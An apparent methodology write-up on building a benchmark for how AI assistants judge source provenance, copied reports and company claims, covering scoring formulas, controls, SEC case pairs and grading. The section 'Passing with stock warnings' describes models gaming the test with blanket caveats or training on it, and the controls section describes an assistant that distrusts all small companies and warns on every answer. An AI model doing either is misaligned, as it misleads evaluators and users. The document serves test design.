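| Measure | Formula | Worked score | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author effect | Average confidence with the independent author − average confidence with the subject as author | 53% − 27% = 26 points | The correct gap for the claim |
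| Copy sensitivity | Average confidence with 20 copies − average confidence with 1 | 45% − 27% = 18 points | Near zero |
| Origin accuracy | Claims for which the answer names the right party ÷ claims with a known origin | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% | Near 100% |
| Needed statements | Answers with a provenance statement ÷ answers that needed one, among those that needed one | 45 ÷ 60 = 75% | Near 100% |
| Needless statements | Answers with a provenance statement ÷ all answers, among those that needed none | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% | Near zero |
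| Brier score | Average of (stated probability − outcome)² | 0.18 (worked out below) | Near zero |

The effects of a payment notice and of a missing entry on the certification list are also differences in average confidence.

**Author effect.** A bigger effect isn't always better. The 26 points in the table come from the earlier estimates for Halden Ridge's press release and an independent engineer's report, but for the price of a kit, the correct gap is close to zero. The team can calculate the correct gap only if it knows how often good and bad products get favourable reports. Shao and colleagues stated those odds in the prompt, so every puzzle had an exact answer. A team could do this for some of its packets and check only the direction of the change in the others.

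Their results also show why a test should score a model's beliefs rather than whether it follows a rule. They told models to count each source once, even in puzzles where several reports from one source made separate errors, so each report added information. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost exactly in all 744 of those puzzles, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165, and its answers improved.

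**Copy sensitivity.** A large fall in confidence is also a mistake, because reprints add nothing to the first report but don't count against it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims after a single report, but none after three copies with a note that they were reprints of one story. The model also rejected every true claim with the same note, so its result on false claims doesn't show good judgment.

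**Origin accuracy.** The grader should check which party the answer names as the source, and accept a link to any page that carries that party's claim. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that in one benchmark of long documents, a fifth of the questions had a copy of a required fact outside the passage marked as correct, and 54% did among questions about financial reports. An assistant that links to a repost but names Halden Ridge as the source should get full marks.

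A model can identify where a claim came from without using that information. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting sources with different track records, then swapped the track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap never changed its choices. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time, but its choices shifted by less than one percentage point depending on whether the reports were independent. A single score would hide these differences, so the team should publish each measure separately.

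The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability an assistant gives each claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If an assistant gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 to three claims, and only the first is true, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the score is 0.18. Somebody who always answered 50% would score 0.25. A low score requires high probabilities for true claims and low probabilities for false ones, so it measures knowledge as well as calibration. To measure calibration alone, the team can check whether about 70% of the claims given a probability near 70% are true.

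When the subjects are invented, the team decides which claims are true. Unless the prompt states the odds, the Brier score therefore depends partly on how well the model guesses the number of liars the team invented. The score is more informative for packets that state the odds and for real claims.

### Controls for excessive distrust

At least half of the invented subjects should be honest and make claims that the assistant can check from the packet, as it could for the stove maker Dunmarrow. The test also needs trivial questions that call for a plain answer, such as when an office opens.

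Suppose an assistant gives a 5% probability to anything a small company writes and 80% to any outsider's report, and adds a warning to every answer. The table compares its scores on a test containing only false company claims with its scores after the team includes an equal number of true claims and some trivial questions.

| Measure | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Copy sensitivity | 0 points | 0 points |
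| Needed statements | 100% | 100% |
| Needless statements | Not measured | 100% |
| Author effect on prices | Not measured | 75 points, when it should be near zero |
| Brier score for company claims | 0.0025 | 0.45 |

This assistant looks almost perfect without the controls, but adding them makes its Brier score much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. An assistant that also distrusted outsiders would have an author effect of zero on accuracy claims, so the author swap would detect it even without the controls.

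One task in the SMeL Test has this weakness. It rewards a model for declining to answer from a single bad page, so a model that always declined would get full marks. Ahdritz and Kleiman also noticed that models sometimes suspected the test's invented material was fictional. That suspicion should affect both versions of a packet about equally and mostly cancel out when the team subtracts one version's score from the other's. But it could make a model look unfair to honest small companies, so the team should ask the same questions about a few dozen real workshops whose claims it has checked itself.

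### Real companies with known outcomes

To test whether an assistant would have helped an actual investor, the team needs real companies instead of invented packets. It should pair each listed company that the SEC later suspended or charged with one that the SEC didn't act against. The two should be similar in size, industry, age, country and amount of promotion. The assistant reads only archived pages from before the SEC acted and estimates each company's risk of trouble. Its score is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher risk to the company that the SEC acted against. Getting 33 of 50 pairs right would be 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

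The choice of cases can bias this score, because regulators pursue some kinds of company more than others. Securities Lawyer 101's *Latest SEC trading suspensions should be a wake-up call for foreign issuers* (2026) counted 14 suspensions between September 2025 and early February 2026. All 14 were foreign issuers, and unknown people had apparently promoted their shares on social media. Unless the pairs match on country, an assistant could score well by distrusting foreign companies. Matching on country of incorporation may not be enough, because some of the suspended companies were incorporated in the Caribbean and run from Asia, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts*.

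Most of the suspension orders attribute the promotion to unknown persons, so a suspended company may even be the victim, as the law firm Cooley points out in *What foreign issuers should know about SEC trading suspensions* (2026). The team should therefore report results for suspensions and charges separately.

The companies without charges are not all clean either. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that actions against public companies fell by 71% in the 2026 fiscal year. The SEC's total number of actions fell by 22%, according to Law360. Some companies that the SEC would have charged a few years ago may now be in the comparison group. If one in ten companies in that group is as bad as the charged company it is paired with, even a perfect assistant will rank only about 95% of pairs correctly.

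The team can depend less on regulators by also scoring companies' old claims. For example, Halden Ridge's later filings show whether the plant it promised for 2024 opened, regardless of what the SEC did. Scoring old claims also gives the test real companies that kept their promises, and both true and false claims for the Brier score.

### When the model already knows the outcome

A model trained after the event may remember what happened. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found an easy way to check. They gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures the model's confidence that it can recall the outcome. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the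 model put about 99.99% on "up". On average, the combined probability dropped almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended.

For this test, the question would be whether the SEC later suspended or charged the company. If a model claims to know the answer for either company, the team should drop the pair, because dropping only that one would leave the other without a match.

Hiding the company's name is a weaker solution. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to predict credit downgrades from transcripts of companies' earnings calls. Masking names and numbers made the predictions worse, even for events after the model's training data ended, so the masking removed useful information. The paper also cites evidence that models can often identify the company anyway. Masking would do even more damage here, because an assistant needs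 names to work out who owns a page.

*DatedGPT* (2026) avoids the leak by training a separate model from scratch on text up to each year. That is useful for research but can't show how ChatGPT or Gemini behaves. The cleanest test of a commercial model uses events that happened after its training data ended. Collecting 50 pairs this way is slow, since there were only 14 suspensions in about four months. The team also has to block ordinary web search, because one query would bring up the SEC's announcement.

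### Fixed pages or live search

Fixed packets give every model the same pages and let the team repeat the test next year. But they leave out the search step, where an assistant may never look for the local newspaper's report on Halden Ridge. Live search includes that step, but the results change daily. To test invented subjects this way, the team would also have to publish false claims on the open web, where real users might find them.

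A private search engine over a fixed collection of pages avoids most of these problems. The assistant writes its own queries, and the newspaper's report appears only if a query matches it. The team can then ask the commercial apps a smaller set of questions about real obscure companies, to see whether the apps behave like the models in the test.

### Grading the answers

Graders read each ordinary answer and decide whether it contains a provenance statement, which claim the statement covers and whom it names. They shouldn't be told which version of the packet the assistant read. Two people should grade the first hundred answers separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, which adjusts their agreement for chance:

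kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of answers and each finds a statement in 70%, chance alone would produce 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% agreement. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.76, which is fairly good. Simple questions help raters agree. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, two of the researchers classified 100 pairs of articles. They agreed on 84 pairs when using nine categories, but on all 100 when deciding only whether the two articles shared a source.

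A language model can grade the remaining answers if the team measures its errors against the human grades. Suppose the model flags 90% of answers that contain a provenance statement and 10% of answers that don't. If it flags 58% of the answers it grades, the corrected rate is (0.58 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 60%.

The team should also run the same packets through the same model twice and compare the results as if they came from two models. The true difference is zero, so if the test finds a clear difference, something is wrong with the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a check of this kind.

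That method also sets limits in advance for what counts as no effect. This matters for copy sensitivity, because a small test can fail to find a significant effect even when a large one exists. The team might decide that 5 points is negligible and pass a model only if the whole confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose one model gives a needed provenance statement 50% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. Select Statistics gives a standard formula for the number of answers needed from each:

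n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its *power*). A slightly different calculation in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 389, so about 390 answers per arm is a safe target. Detecting a difference between 50% and 70% takes 95 answers per arm.

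The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so the test needs 390 different subjects. If the team asked ten questions about each of 39 subjects, and answers about the same subject had a correlation of 0.5, the 390 answers would give only as much precision as about 71 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions could triple the margin of error on a real benchmark.

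The test needs fewer subjects if both models answer questions about the same ones, because the team can then analyse the difference for each subject, as Miller recommends. If the two models' answers have a correlation of 0.5, about 190 subjects are enough to detect a difference between 50% and 60%, which is why the test starts with 200. Asking each question several times also reduces noise, but it can't replace more subjects. The team can use the Python library *evalci* (2026) for these paired and grouped comparisons.

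### What existing tools offer

The most relevant tool for conflicting sources comes from Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*. A language model breaks an answer into separate claims and marks each retrieved page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. One score is the share of claims that have pages on both sides. The other averages this ratio over all the claims:

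contradicting pages ÷ (supporting pages + contradicting pages)

Lower scores are better. On a benchmark of 2,293 examples, the tool was about 93% accurate at detecting whether a claim had conflicting evidence.

But ConflictScore treats all pages as equally reliable, which it acknowledges as a limitation. For Halden Ridge, eighteen pages support the claim that the process works at commercial scale and two contradict it. An answer making that claim scores 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10, while an answer describing a small demonstration plant scores 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90, so the wrong answer gets the much better score. If the team counted the eighteen promotional pages as one, the scores would be 0.67 and 0.33, and the right answer would have the better one.

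ConflictScore may also penalise careful attribution. An answer such as "the company reports one thing and the newspaper another" can be split into two claims, each with evidence against it. The ConflictScore paper suggests this may be why detailed instructions to attribute information didn't reliably improve scores. The page-by-page labels are still useful if the team adds the origin of each page and scores attribution separately.

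*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded 3,996 sources cited by language models, Google Search and AI search tools on eight criteria, including accuracy, objectivity and accountability. It checked its model grader against human experts. A team could use *SourceBench* to see whether an assistant finds good pages, but it doesn't measure how far the assistant believes a poor page or what the assistant tells the user about that page.

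### Passing with stock warnings

The easiest way to game the test is to add "this comes from the company and I couldn't verify it" to every answer. The warning then appears in 100% of the answers that need it, but also in 100% of those that don't. A model can also game the test less obviously by adding the warning only when it doesn't recognise the subject's name. To catch this, the test needs questions about both the price and the accuracy of the same kit, including versions in which an independent laboratory has confirmed the accuracy.

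An assistant might also attribute the 91% figure to Halden Ridge and then recommend the shares as if someone else had confirmed it. Graders should count an attribution only if it names the right party for the right claim, and the team should compare the answer's conclusion with the probability the assistant gave separately. If the assistant adds a warning but is equally confident whoever wrote the report, it has not taken the source into account.

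A developer could also train a model on the published test, perhaps by accident. The team should publish its method and a few sample packets, keep the rest private and generate new subjects for each round. It should also vary the questions, so that a model can't learn to give a warning every time it sees "Is this kit accurate?"

### How promoters would adapt

Promoters could also learn from a published test which clues to remove. They could rewrite each copy of a press release, correct the shared errors and spread the copies over a month. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, text-matching software caught none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced. Comparing names, numbers and quotations caught 91% of one model's rewrites, but only 74% when that model invented details to make the copies look like original reporting. Two outlets that agree on a false story without copying each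 other would leave even fewer clues.

Promoters could also invent credentials, since a claimed source can influence a model even when nothing confirms it. Some packets should mention an "independent laboratory" that has no address, staff or record of the test.

The test also needs packets in which independent reports are falsely described as copies. A rival could exploit an assistant that discounts copied reports by falsely claiming that an honest company's good reviews all came from one agency. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim backed by three differently worded reports, but only 36% when a note described the reports as rewrites of one story. That drop would be a mistake if the reports were actually independent.

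Before each round, someone outside the team should try to write promotional packets that beat the current test, and the team should report the results for those packets separately. The test should give the most weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a certification body's own list or several years of audited accounts.
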